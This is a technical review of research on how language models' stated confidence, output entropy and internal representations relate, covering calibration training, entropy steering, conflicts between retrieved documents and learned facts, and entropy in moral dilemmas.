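In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their output distributions. They tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two tasks with free-form answers. In the classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model had given to the chosen option, which usually falls as entropy rises.

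Across individual questions, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and the probability it gave its answer averaged only 0.135. So when a model rated its confidence 9 on one question and 7 on another, it had often given the second answer a higher probability.

The researchers also averaged both measures over all questions for each combination of task, model and prompt, and correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.48 over all combinations, 0.26 for base models and about zero for instruction-tuned models. The overall correlation is the highest because tuned models scored higher on both measures, so combining the two groups produces a correlation even if there is none within each group.

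The result of about zero means that tuned models with higher average ratings on a task didn't tend to have higher average probabilities. A tuned model's rating may still carry some information about a particular question. On individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.172 for tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that chance could explain.

The tuned models' stated confidence was less well calibrated than the base models', with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 compared with 0.191. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because those for the base models included two worked examples, while those for the tuned models only described the format.

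### Why bunched values hide a relation

Many of the tuned models' probabilities were close to 1, and many of their ratings were near the top of the scale. A correlation is hard to detect when values vary so little. Suppose a model's stated confidence always equals its probability plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the correlation is

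0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.89

If tuning reduces the standard deviation of the probabilities to 0.02, the correlation falls to about 0.20, even though the model's ratings are as accurate as before.

Rounding also removes information. On a two-option question, a probability of 0.96 gives an entropy of 0.24 bits and a probability of 0.999 gives 0.01 bits, but a model that reports its confidence in whole numbers would rate both 10 out of 10.

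Zhang and colleagues therefore describe stated confidence as a lossy channel. In their regression, the spread of the ratings predicted their correlation with probability better than the model's family or version did. But a wider spread also went with larger gaps between ratings and probabilities, so spreading the ratings out wouldn't by itself make them accurate.

Adding criticism, approval or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the models' stated confidence but weakened its correlation with their probabilities. Telling models to base their confidence ratings on their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

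For tasks with free-form answers, the researchers computed semantic entropy from five samples. Stated confidence was usually more strongly related to semantic entropy in tuned models than in base models, and the relation was stronger on TriviaQA than on CoQA.

Even weakly informative confidence ratings can be useful. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each classification question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. Weighting the votes by stated confidence gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for a simple majority vote.

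### Where stated confidence comes from

If stated confidence doesn't come from the output distribution, it must come from somewhere else inside the network. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for that source in Google's Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating.

Researchers used activation steering, adding a chosen pattern to the network's activations at one position and measuring the effect on the output. Adding a high-confidence pattern at the line break after the answer raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence one lowered it. Steering had no effect at the last token before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities for the first answer token.

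Swapping activations gave a similar result. When the researchers took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence one, the model stated lower confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The network therefore seems to evaluate an answer as soon as it is complete and to store that evaluation for use when it is asked for a rating.

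Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's average log probability.

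A model can also describe its own output correctly without special access to it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then estimated its sampling temperature. The estimates followed the style of the sentence instead of the actual setting, and a different model that read the same text did just as well. The test is hard because the network can infer the temperature only from the tokens in the text.

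Grammar is a fairer test because the relevant probabilities come from the model itself. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own sentence probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

A model's activations may contain information about its internal state that its answers leave out. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than chance, but in the two models examined most closely, a probe detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer but tended to state lower confidence in it when its computation had been altered. Its stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with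 an AUROC of 0.647.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Language models may report their uncertainty badly because their training never rewarded them for reporting it well. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition When Trained to Predict Their Own Accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to do this and examined what the models learned.

The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, they recorded the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option, then trained a copy of the model to predict this probability before an answer was generated. The copy had a small set of added parameters and a probe that computed the prediction from the last layer's activations. It could no longer answer questions, so it worked only as a separate predictor and could not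 describe its confidence in conversation.

Before training, the confidence that models stated in words correlated at 0.04 with this measure of accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.73 with it on topics not in the training data. The comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of switching from words to a probe, but the improvement occurred in every model and on every set of questions.

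The predictions could have reached this level in either of two ways. The models might have learned when their answers were right, or only when their answers were concentrated on one option. To separate these, Yax and colleagues also calculated what they call output consistency, which is entropy turned upside down and rescaled:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one is certain.

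Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.85 and the other three 0.05 each. Its consistency is about 0.58, whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.85 if the answer is A, but 0.05 if the answer is B. A predictor based on consistency would give the same number in both cases, so it would not detect that the model is confidently wrong when the answer is B.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5 9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. The largest errors were on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, because it often predicted high accuracy there. Its predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. To predict an accuracy as low as 5%, a model would have to detect that it favoured a wrong answer.

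On arithmetic, by contrast, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test problems closely resembled the training problems, even though they belonged to a different category. On science and medical questions, the predictions of the models trained on arithmetic again correlated more strongly with consistency.

The same difference appeared between individual questions. The researchers measured how similar each test question was to its 100 nearest training questions. Predictions were closer to the model's accuracy for similar questions and closer to its consistency for dissimilar ones. The models also learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned to follow accuracy later, and this didn't generalize far beyond the training topics.

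Yax and colleagues explain this by comparing a model with an outside observer. An observer who sees which arithmetic problems a model gets wrong can learn to predict its results on similar problems, but this helps little in predicting its results on philosophy or eye disease. The model can use the concentration of its own answers on any question. However, a thoroughly learned false belief can produce the same concentration as a true one, so training of this kind may not teach a model to detect its confident errors on new subjects.

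Consistency is still a useful substitute in a model that is usually right when its answers are concentrated, which is why the correlation with accuracy reached 0.81 on medical questions. The experiment tested only small models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. A model that can check its working might find errors that can't be detected from its initial answer distribution.

### Training models to state an entropy-based estimate

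If training on correctness mostly teaches a model to estimate its entropy, developers could use entropy as the target from the start. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, did this with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each training question, turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the answers are to each other. The von Neumann entropy of this table of similarities, −Σ λ log λ, measures how much the meanings vary, where the λ are the table's eigenvalues after scaling them to add up to 1. If all the answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If half have one meaning and half an unrelated one, it is 1 bit.
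2. Convert the entropy to a probability that the answer is wrong. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to questions with known answers, a method called Platt scaling. This keeps the order of the scores but turns them into calibrated probabilities.
3. Show the model a question and an answer it has already given, and have it reason about its uncertainty and state a number u. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewards it for being close to the target t:

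reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

If the target is 0.30, stating 0.32 earns a reward of 0.95 and stating 0.70 earns 0.60.

The researchers compared this with a reward based only on whether each answer was right. They trained both versions on trivia and general-knowledge questions, then tested them on new questions of the same kind and on GSM8K. The last column gives the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and the entropy-based target on the knowledge questions.

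| Model | ECE, knowledge | AUROC, knowledge | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 | 0.03 |
| Untrained, reasons first | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 | 0.17 |
| Trained on correctness | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 | 0.52 |
| Trained on entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 | 0.67 |

Before training, the model's stated uncertainty had almost no relation to the entropy-based target. Training strengthened this relation, so the model can learn to report something close to its own answer entropy. Producing this report takes less compute than calculating semantic entropy.

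The entropy target improved calibration but not ranking. On GSM8K, both trained versions separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, and their calibration errors differed because of the overall level of the numbers they reported. Part of the improvement in calibration probably comes from Platt scaling, which had already matched the targets to the model's accuracy.

Training on correctness alone raised the correlation with the entropy-based target to 0.52. This result fits the finding by Yax and colleagues that such training teaches models about their own consistency. But the correlation would also rise if both numbers just predicted errors well.

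The entropy target can train a model to be confident about its mistakes. Suppose all the sampled answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and Platt scaling turns this zero entropy into a 10% chance of error. A model that states 10% gets a reward of 0.95. Under the correctness reward, which is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated chance of error and the outcome, the same statement would get only 0.19. Jenane and colleagues tested only one model, so it is unclear how well the method works on other models.

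### Entropy inside the network

A model could report its entropy only if some part of the network represented it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found such a representation in Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped the network's activations by the entropy of the next-token distribution and averaged each group. The averages formed a curve ordered by entropy, so the activations indicated roughly how high the entropy was. Yax and colleagues also found that a probe halfway through the network could predict consistency.

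G. and Lindsey then tested whether this representation controls the output's entropy. They steered the instruction-tuned model's activations towards each of 20 points along the curve, which covered entropies from 0 to 0.93 nats. If the representation set the output's entropy, that entropy should have changed by about the same amount, but it changed by only 0.04 nats in chat responses and 0.06 in web text. The representation therefore seems to reflect the entropy without setting it. The test covered only one model and layers 4 to 20, so a different representation, or one in a later layer, might have more influence.

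A representation of surprisal did affect the output. Steering towards the activations that normally follow an improbable token raised entropy, and steering towards those that follow a probable one lowered it. The researchers found the same relation when they appended different tokens to a fixed text:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the new token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the token's surprisal. Entropy rises after a token that is more surprising than expected. For ordinary web text, β was close to zero, so entropy barely changed after a token with the expected surprisal. In the chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell after such a token.

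This may partly explain why tuned models have lower entropy on text they wrote themselves. G. and Lindsey had five tuned models answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the responses. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own responses. The base version of Llama did not show this pattern. Measuring a tuned model's entropy on text by people or other models will therefore give higher values than measuring it as the model writes, regardless of what the model has learned about the subject.

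Entropy also rose when the text differed from what the model would have written. For the request "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the researchers began the tuned model's response with "Haggis is". The rest of the response had higher entropy than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. In the base model, it had lower entropy, perhaps because the opening narrowed down an otherwise free choice.

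When asked, the tuned Llama model could often identify when someone else had written the start of its response, but it apparently didn't use its entropy to do so. The researchers reversed the model's answer by replacing its stored information about the user's request with information from a different request. They then split the resulting change into the part along the directions representing entropy and surprisal, and the rest. The first part alone had no effect on the answer, while the rest reproduced the full reversal. A report can therefore match a difference in entropy without relying on the model's representation of entropy.

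### Raising or lowering entropy on request

Models can change their entropy in response to instructions, though not precisely. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (ICML 2026) prompted open models to make their output as certain or as uncertain as possible when choosing between two options with no right answer. Several models moved their entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit instructions worked better.

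This is compatible with the earlier finding that GPT-4o chose A every time when told to choose it 70% of the time, because making a distribution flatter or sharper is easier than matching particular probabilities.

The researchers also compared activations under the different instructions and found a direction that the models used when following them. Steering along it changed entropy even when the prompt had no such instruction. Earlier, *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn et al., 2024) described a steering pattern built by weighting an agent's activations by the entropy of its decisions. Adding the pattern made the agent's actions more varied and changed the uncertainty it expressed in words.

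These results seem to conflict with the tiny effect that G. and Lindsey measured, but the experiments steered along directions found in different ways. A direction found by comparing instructions may represent a request for variety, which can influence the next choice, while one found by sorting ordinary text by entropy may only reflect a result that other parts of the network have already determined. This doesn't fully explain the result from Rahn et al., whose pattern also came from entropy, but they measured variation in an agent's actions, not next-token entropy in ordinary text.

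Entropy can therefore reflect an instruction as well as the model's knowledge. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good names for a project. If the prompt asks for a firm decision, the model might give one name a probability of 0.98, for an entropy of 0.14 bits. If the prompt asks it to keep both options open, the model might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. Its knowledge of the names is the same in both cases. Researchers who compare entropy across prompts need to keep such instructions the same, including any in a hidden system prompt. The ICML experiment used only choices without a right answer, so it doesn't show how far an instruction could raise a model's entropy on a question whose answer the model has learned well.

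## Does entropy rise when the prompt contradicts what the model learned?

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some of those documents contradict facts that the model learned in training. Such documents raised output entropy in some experiments, but in others models gave a document's false answer with very low entropy.

### Conflict without entropy, and entropy without conflict

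Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, A and B, and separate parts of the network can add to each answer's logit. If one part adds 4 to A's logit and another adds 4 to B's, each answer has a probability of 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. If no part adds anything, both logits are 0 and the entropy is again 1 bit, even though there is no conflict.

| Added to A | Added to B | Probability of A | Entropy | Internal conflict |
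|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 1 bit | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 bit | No |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 0.13 bits | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 0.13 bits | No |

High entropy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for internal conflict. When the contributions are 8 and 4, the network's support for B is as strong as it was when the odds were even, but it is barely visible in the output.

The raw logits would separate these four cases, but they aren't a reliable guide either. A logit of 4 can come from one part of the model adding 4, or from one part adding 10 and another subtracting 6.

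In real networks, one part can change what a later part computes, so their effects don't simply add up. For example, a document might stop the network from recalling a fact instead of outweighing it. The argument still holds, because entropy depends only on the final logits, and very different computations can produce the same logits.

### How researchers create a contradiction

Studies usually test this by taking a fact and writing a false version of it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them for the capital of Poland. They made 47,299 prompts by pairing 218 countries with other countries' capitals.

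A false statement creates a conflict only if the model has learned something different, so researchers also ask the question without the statement. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smaller Pythia models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test set. When these models repeated a false author from the prompt, they had no learned answer to override. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) excludes questions that a model couldn't answer correctly on its own. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model's own answer, right or wrong, with the alternatives to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

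The effect of a contradiction depends heavily on how the prompt presents it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one contradicting sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already answered the question themselves, the figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Some questions were about obscure films and books, so not every case was a real conflict. The test also used a temperature of 0, so the results show which answer was most probable but not by how much.

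Instruction tuning has no consistent effect on how often a model gives the answer it learned. In the tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, it lowered the share of learned answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models and raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral 3. Rewording the question alone could change the share by up to 95 points.

### Misleading passages and confident errors

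In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) varied only the passage supplied with each question. They took 3,000 questions from two collections that include supporting passages and had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but wrong versions of the passages. Fanar1 9B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 with the correct passage and 15 with the misleading one.

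Correct passages made the models more accurate and less uncertain. With misleading passages, the share of right answers was close to zero for many questions. On questions that a model mostly got right on its own but mostly got wrong with the misleading passage, uncertainty became more concentrated at low values in all three models. It should have risen on these questions if it reflected the contradiction.

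Their measure of uncertainty was not entropy but

K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

where the aₖ are the K largest logits. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on the overall level of the logits, and falls as that level rises. Logits of 10, 7 and 7 give 0.11, and logits of 20, 17 and 17 give 0.05.

In one case, published logits show that entropy fell when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B who the president of the United States was. With no passage in the prompt, "Joe" had a logit of 30.6 and the next-highest token on their list had 25.9. When the prompt falsely stated that someone called Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the first token of "Oliver" had a logit of 45.3 and the next-highest had 32.0. Entropy over the listed tokens fell from about 0.14 bits to almost zero.

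Three features of the experiment make this result less surprising. The prompt told the models to answer only from the sources, so a model that followed a false passage was following its instructions. The researchers also selected questions whose answers had changed from mostly right to mostly wrong, which excluded questions where the two answers remained evenly matched. And they averaged only the lowest uncertainty scores in each response, which may miss high uncertainty at other tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a model can contradict what it learned with little sign of uncertainty, but not how common this is among such contradictions.

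### When a contradiction raises entropy

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025), by contrast, reports that entropy rose when a document in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned and fell when the document supported it. The paper measured token entropy where four instruction-tuned models gave the key part of their answer, with and without a document. The rise was smaller in two of the four comparisons.

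The difference between the two studies may come from how evenly matched the answers were. In *Parameters vs. Context*, of the answers that came from either the model's learned knowledge or the document, 31% to 56% were learned, depending on the model. Neither source dominated, which makes high entropy more likely. Zhou and colleagues selected questions where the document's answer had clearly prevailed.

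Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) found both patterns in *When Evidence Conflicts*, a study of health questions. They gave six open models 920 yes-or-no questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The table shows averages over the six models. With two options, ranking answers by confidence is equivalent to ranking them by entropy, so the AUROC applies to both.

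| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Misleading only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, misleading first | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

Adding the misleading document to the correct one raised average entropy by 0.085 when the correct one came first and by 0.110 when it came second. These changes are modest, since the maximum entropy is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Adding the correct document to the misleading one lowered average entropy by 0.015 when the correct one came first, with decreases in four of the six models. The prompt now contained two contradictory documents, but the added one agreed with the answer the models usually gave on their own.

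Subtracting these changes from each other shows that entropy was also about 0.10 higher with the misleading document alone than with the correct document alone, and it was higher in all six models. Despite this average increase, entropy no longer helped to find the errors when models had the misleading document, as the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. A possible explanation is that models are more certain when they follow the misleading document and answer wrongly than when they don't follow it and answer correctly.

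Two documents that contradict each other may not noticeably raise the entropy on an individual question. When Han and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B whether exercise can lower cholesterol, it answered "yes" if the correct document came first and "no" if the misleading one did. It gave each answer a probability of almost 100%, and the published margins imply an entropy of less than 0.002 bits in both cases. Across all models, reversing the order of the documents changed 18.6% of the answers.

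Entropy measured before a model sees a document is a weak predictor of whether the document will change its answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared semantic entropy without a document to how far adding one shifted the output. The correlation was 0.003 for Llama 2 7B on facts that had changed over time. But without a document, the three models they tested answered only 7% to 13% of questions correctly, whether or not the facts had changed, so many of the documents probably filled a gap instead of contradicting something the model had learned.

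### What happens inside the network

Experiments that intervene in the network can show how it arrives at one answer. Earlier research found that some attention heads mainly carry learned answers and others mainly carry answers from the prompt. Removing some of these heads can change which answer a model gives. However, Fouilhé and colleagues cite 2025 research in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and in which the effects of several interventions were not additive.

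Paraselli and colleagues found a case where a document prevents a model from recalling a learned fact, instead of outweighing the fact once recalled. They gave vision-language models a false text about a celebrity, building or artwork, then either named the subject or showed a picture of it. In the early and middle layers, feed-forward components add learned facts to the representation of the subject. When the researchers stopped the subject's tokens from attending to the false text, models shifted strongly towards the learned answer if the subject was named. The shift mostly disappeared when they also held the feed-forward components at the outputs produced before attention was blocked, so the false text had been suppressing those components.

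In the earlier example, a document that works this way reduces the learned answer's contribution from 4 towards 0, rather than adding 8 to its own answer. Low output entropy then reflects a conflict that the network resolved in its early layers.

With pictures, the models took more layers to identify the subject, and the suppression came too late. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the learned answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. The larger Gemma 3 27B had almost no gap, so this mechanism doesn't produce the same behaviour in every model.

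Sometimes the competition lasts until the final layers. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer an arithmetic operation from several examples, one of which used a different operation. The middle layers represented both operations, and a preference emerged only in the late layers. By the last layer shown, the probability of the right operation fell from 0.53 to 0.39, and that of the wrong one rose from 0 to 0.22. The models could not do the task without examples, so this conflict was between parts of the prompt.

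*Where Knowledge Collides* found similar timing when the contradiction was in the training data. It compared next-token entropy at each layer of two GPT-2 XL models, one trained on contradictory facts and the other on consistent facts. Entropy fell at the same rate in both models until layer 40 of 48.

Some components may also adjust entropy directly. Entropy neurons in a network's last layer change how spread out the probabilities are, with little effect on their order. Tighidet and colleagues replaced the activations of 12 such neurons in Microsoft's Phi-1.5 with their average values. This changed the model's answers more often than nearly all interventions on random neurons did, mostly towards copying the false statement in the prompt. The effect was small, though. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor what the model had learned, 2.5% switched to the false statement, compared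 with 0.3% for random neurons. Of the answers that had matched what the model had learned, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Still, because of such neurons, two models with the same competition between answers could have different output entropy.

Probes can detect a contradiction before the model begins its answer. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained probes on Llama 3 8B to tell whether a document contradicted or supported the model's own answer. Accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers and peaked at about 90% in layer 14. Probes that predicted which answer the model would give performed best about two layers later. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network registers a conflict before resolving it.

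The probe may also have learned to detect text that doesn't fit together, which could explain part of its accuracy. The researchers built their main dataset by replacing names in existing passages, and Jeripity Venkata notes that such passages often still contain details that fit the original name. The probe's ability to distinguish two kinds of prompt also doesn't prove that the network was actively supporting both answers.

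Conflict is harder to detect in long responses with any method that averages over tokens. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) trained a probe to check every token for conflict and had to give extra weight to the tokens that showed it, because they were extremely rare. Averaging token entropy over the whole response could hide them.

### Comparing outputs with and without the document

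Researchers who have access to token probabilities can run the same question twice, with and without the document, and compare the two distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different they are:

JSD = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

p is the distribution without the document, and q is the distribution with it. The result is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 bit if they have no answers in common. In the table, a document supports either answer A or answer B, and each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of A and B.

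| What happens | Without document | With document | Change in entropy | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document supports A, model keeps A | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Document supports B, model switches to B | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0 | 0.71 bits |
| Document supports B, model is evenly split | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.71 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Document supports B, model keeps A | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
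| Document supports B, model had no preference | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95 | −0.71 bits | 0.21 bits |

When the model switches from A to B, its entropy is 0.29 bits both before and after, so entropy alone doesn't show the switch. The divergence does, but it is also above zero when a document supplies a fact the model lacked, so researchers need to check whether the model favoured an answer beforehand.

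The comparison can also distinguish the two kinds of even split from the start of this section. Dividing q by p for each answer, then scaling the results to add up to 1, estimates the document's contribution. If the model gave A 0.95 without the document and is evenly split between A and B with it, the document's contribution is 0.05 for A and 0.95 for B. The document therefore conflicts with the learned answer, strongly favoring B over A. If the model was evenly split both times, the contribution is also even and shows no sign of conflict. This calculation assumes that the two influences multiply, which is the same as adding their logits. Where a document suppresses recall, as in the experiment by Paraselli and colleagues, the estimate combines that suppression with the document's support for its own answer.

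*Parameters vs. Context* uses this ratio to control which source a model follows. Its method adjusts a token's probabilities only where the document has raised the entropy. On questions with false documents, 43.5% of the answers Llama 3 8B drew from either source were normally learned ones. The method could lower this share to 9.9% or raise it to 71.9%, so a rise in entropy identified many of the tokens that mattered. But the method would not adjust the confident switch in the table, because entropy stays the same there.

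Other comparisons use whole answers instead of tokens. Marjanović and colleagues sample answers with and without a document, group them by meaning as in semantic entropy, and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of groups. Because some of these pairs have different meanings, the score can be above zero even if the document changed nothing. For example, if a model's sampled answers include both Paris and Rome with and without the document, the pairs that match Paris with Rome would make the score positive.

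*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) also defines conflict as a divergence between the two distributions, but it asks the model to state its own answer instead of calculating probabilities. The document is already in the prompt at that point, so it may influence the answer. Asking the question in a separate prompt without the document avoids this problem.

Neither approach can detect a contradiction that the model ignores. In the table, a model that keeps A has the same two distributions whether the document supports A or B. Finding such cases requires a separate estimate of what the document supports. *ERA* (2026) estimates the support from the model's memory and from the document separately, then calculates a conflict score from the two estimates. But the score compares whether each source provides enough support for an answer, not which answer it supports.

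The mere presence of extra text may also shift the distribution. Fouilhé and colleagues placed 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between a false statement and the question. The share of Pythia 2.8B's answers that repeated the false statement rose from 29% to 93%, while the share fell for many Qwen3 and Ministral models. Researchers can separate the effect of a contradiction from that of added length by running the question a third time with an unrelated passage of the same length.

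## Does entropy rise when a model's values or instructions conflict?

Unlike a conflict over facts, a moral dilemma can have good reasons on both sides, as when keeping a friend's secret means lying to someone else. Models' choices usually have higher entropy in dilemmas than in clear-cut moral scenarios. But dilemmas are also harder to judge, people disagree about them more, and either choice may be acceptable, so the higher entropy doesn't by itself show internal conflict. Researchers found only a weak correlation between choice entropy and disagreement inside the network, and it has several possible explanations besides internal conflict.

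### From answers to choices

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 tuned models on 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In the other 680, neither action is clearly better. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and the model must choose whether to help.

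Because a model produces text rather than actions, the researchers sampled responses and used a set of rules to group them by the action they favoured, much as semantic entropy groups responses by meaning. They then estimated the entropy over these groups, which they call action entropy.

The wording of a question can also change the choice, so the researchers asked each question in six forms, using three templates (choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, or compare the two actions) with the actions listed in both orders. They averaged the six resulting distributions. The entropy of this average equals the mean entropy of the six distributions plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is zero if the wording makes no difference. The table uses three imaginary models to show why the two parts matter.

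| Model | Entropy within a form | Divergence between forms | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, however the question is worded | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always picks the action listed first | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Prefers one action by 80 to 20 in every form | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0.72 bits |

If a model always picks the action listed first, its answer is certain for each order of the actions, but averaging over both orders gives the same high entropy as a model with even odds. Scherrer and colleagues found milder versions of both patterns. In the clear-cut scenarios, the smallest models had unusually high entropy overall. Three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the wording, while small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain whatever the wording.

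Most other models gave the better action a high probability in the clear-cut scenarios and were much less certain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, often had a clear preference even in the ambiguous scenarios. Their entropy averaged about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to an 80/20 split. In the scenario about the dying mother, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all assigned a probability of at least 75% to refusing to help.

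Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave these models preferences that carried over to ambiguous cases. Such training can sharpen a model's output distribution, which fits this explanation. But these models were also mostly larger than the rest, and the survey included no base versions for comparison.

Some choices in the method also affect the figures. If a model gave no valid answer to a question form, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5 for each action, which adds 1 bit of entropy unrelated to any dilemma. They also took only five samples per form in the clear-cut scenarios, so one stray answer raised the estimate for that form from 0 to 0.72 bits.

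### What later studies of dilemmas measured

When models declined to answer moral questions, Scherrer and colleagues told them to choose anyway. Models often decline when they are allowed to. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let models refer decisions to someone else, and they did so in 68% to 100% of cases on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare. If a model has to choose between two options and is evenly split, the entropy is 1 bit. If it can also refer the decision and does so 98% of the time, with the rest still evenly split, the entropy falls to 0.16 bits. The dilemma is the same, but the entropy now mostly reflects how consistently the model declines to choose.

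In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, people also often declined to choose between closely balanced patients. The paper warns that models may convey more confidence than people do in these cases.

Several studies report which values models prefer, not how certain they are. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas in which each action served a different value. Models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time and long-term over short-term benefits 84% of the time, but mercy over justice only 68% of the time. The study used a temperature of 0, so a model that gave truth a probability of 0.51 in every truth-versus-loyalty dilemma would have chosen truth 100% of the time, even though its entropy was almost 1 bit in each.

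These percentages also cover only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in all four versions of the prompt, which probably excluded many of the closest decisions. Even the most consistent model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varied its choice between versions in 17% of the dilemmas.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured entropy in moral verdicts. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V3 to judge 2,939 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, then changed details of the stories. They calculated each verdict's entropy from repeated runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated probability that a change to the story reversed the verdict rose from 15–25% at an entropy of about 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

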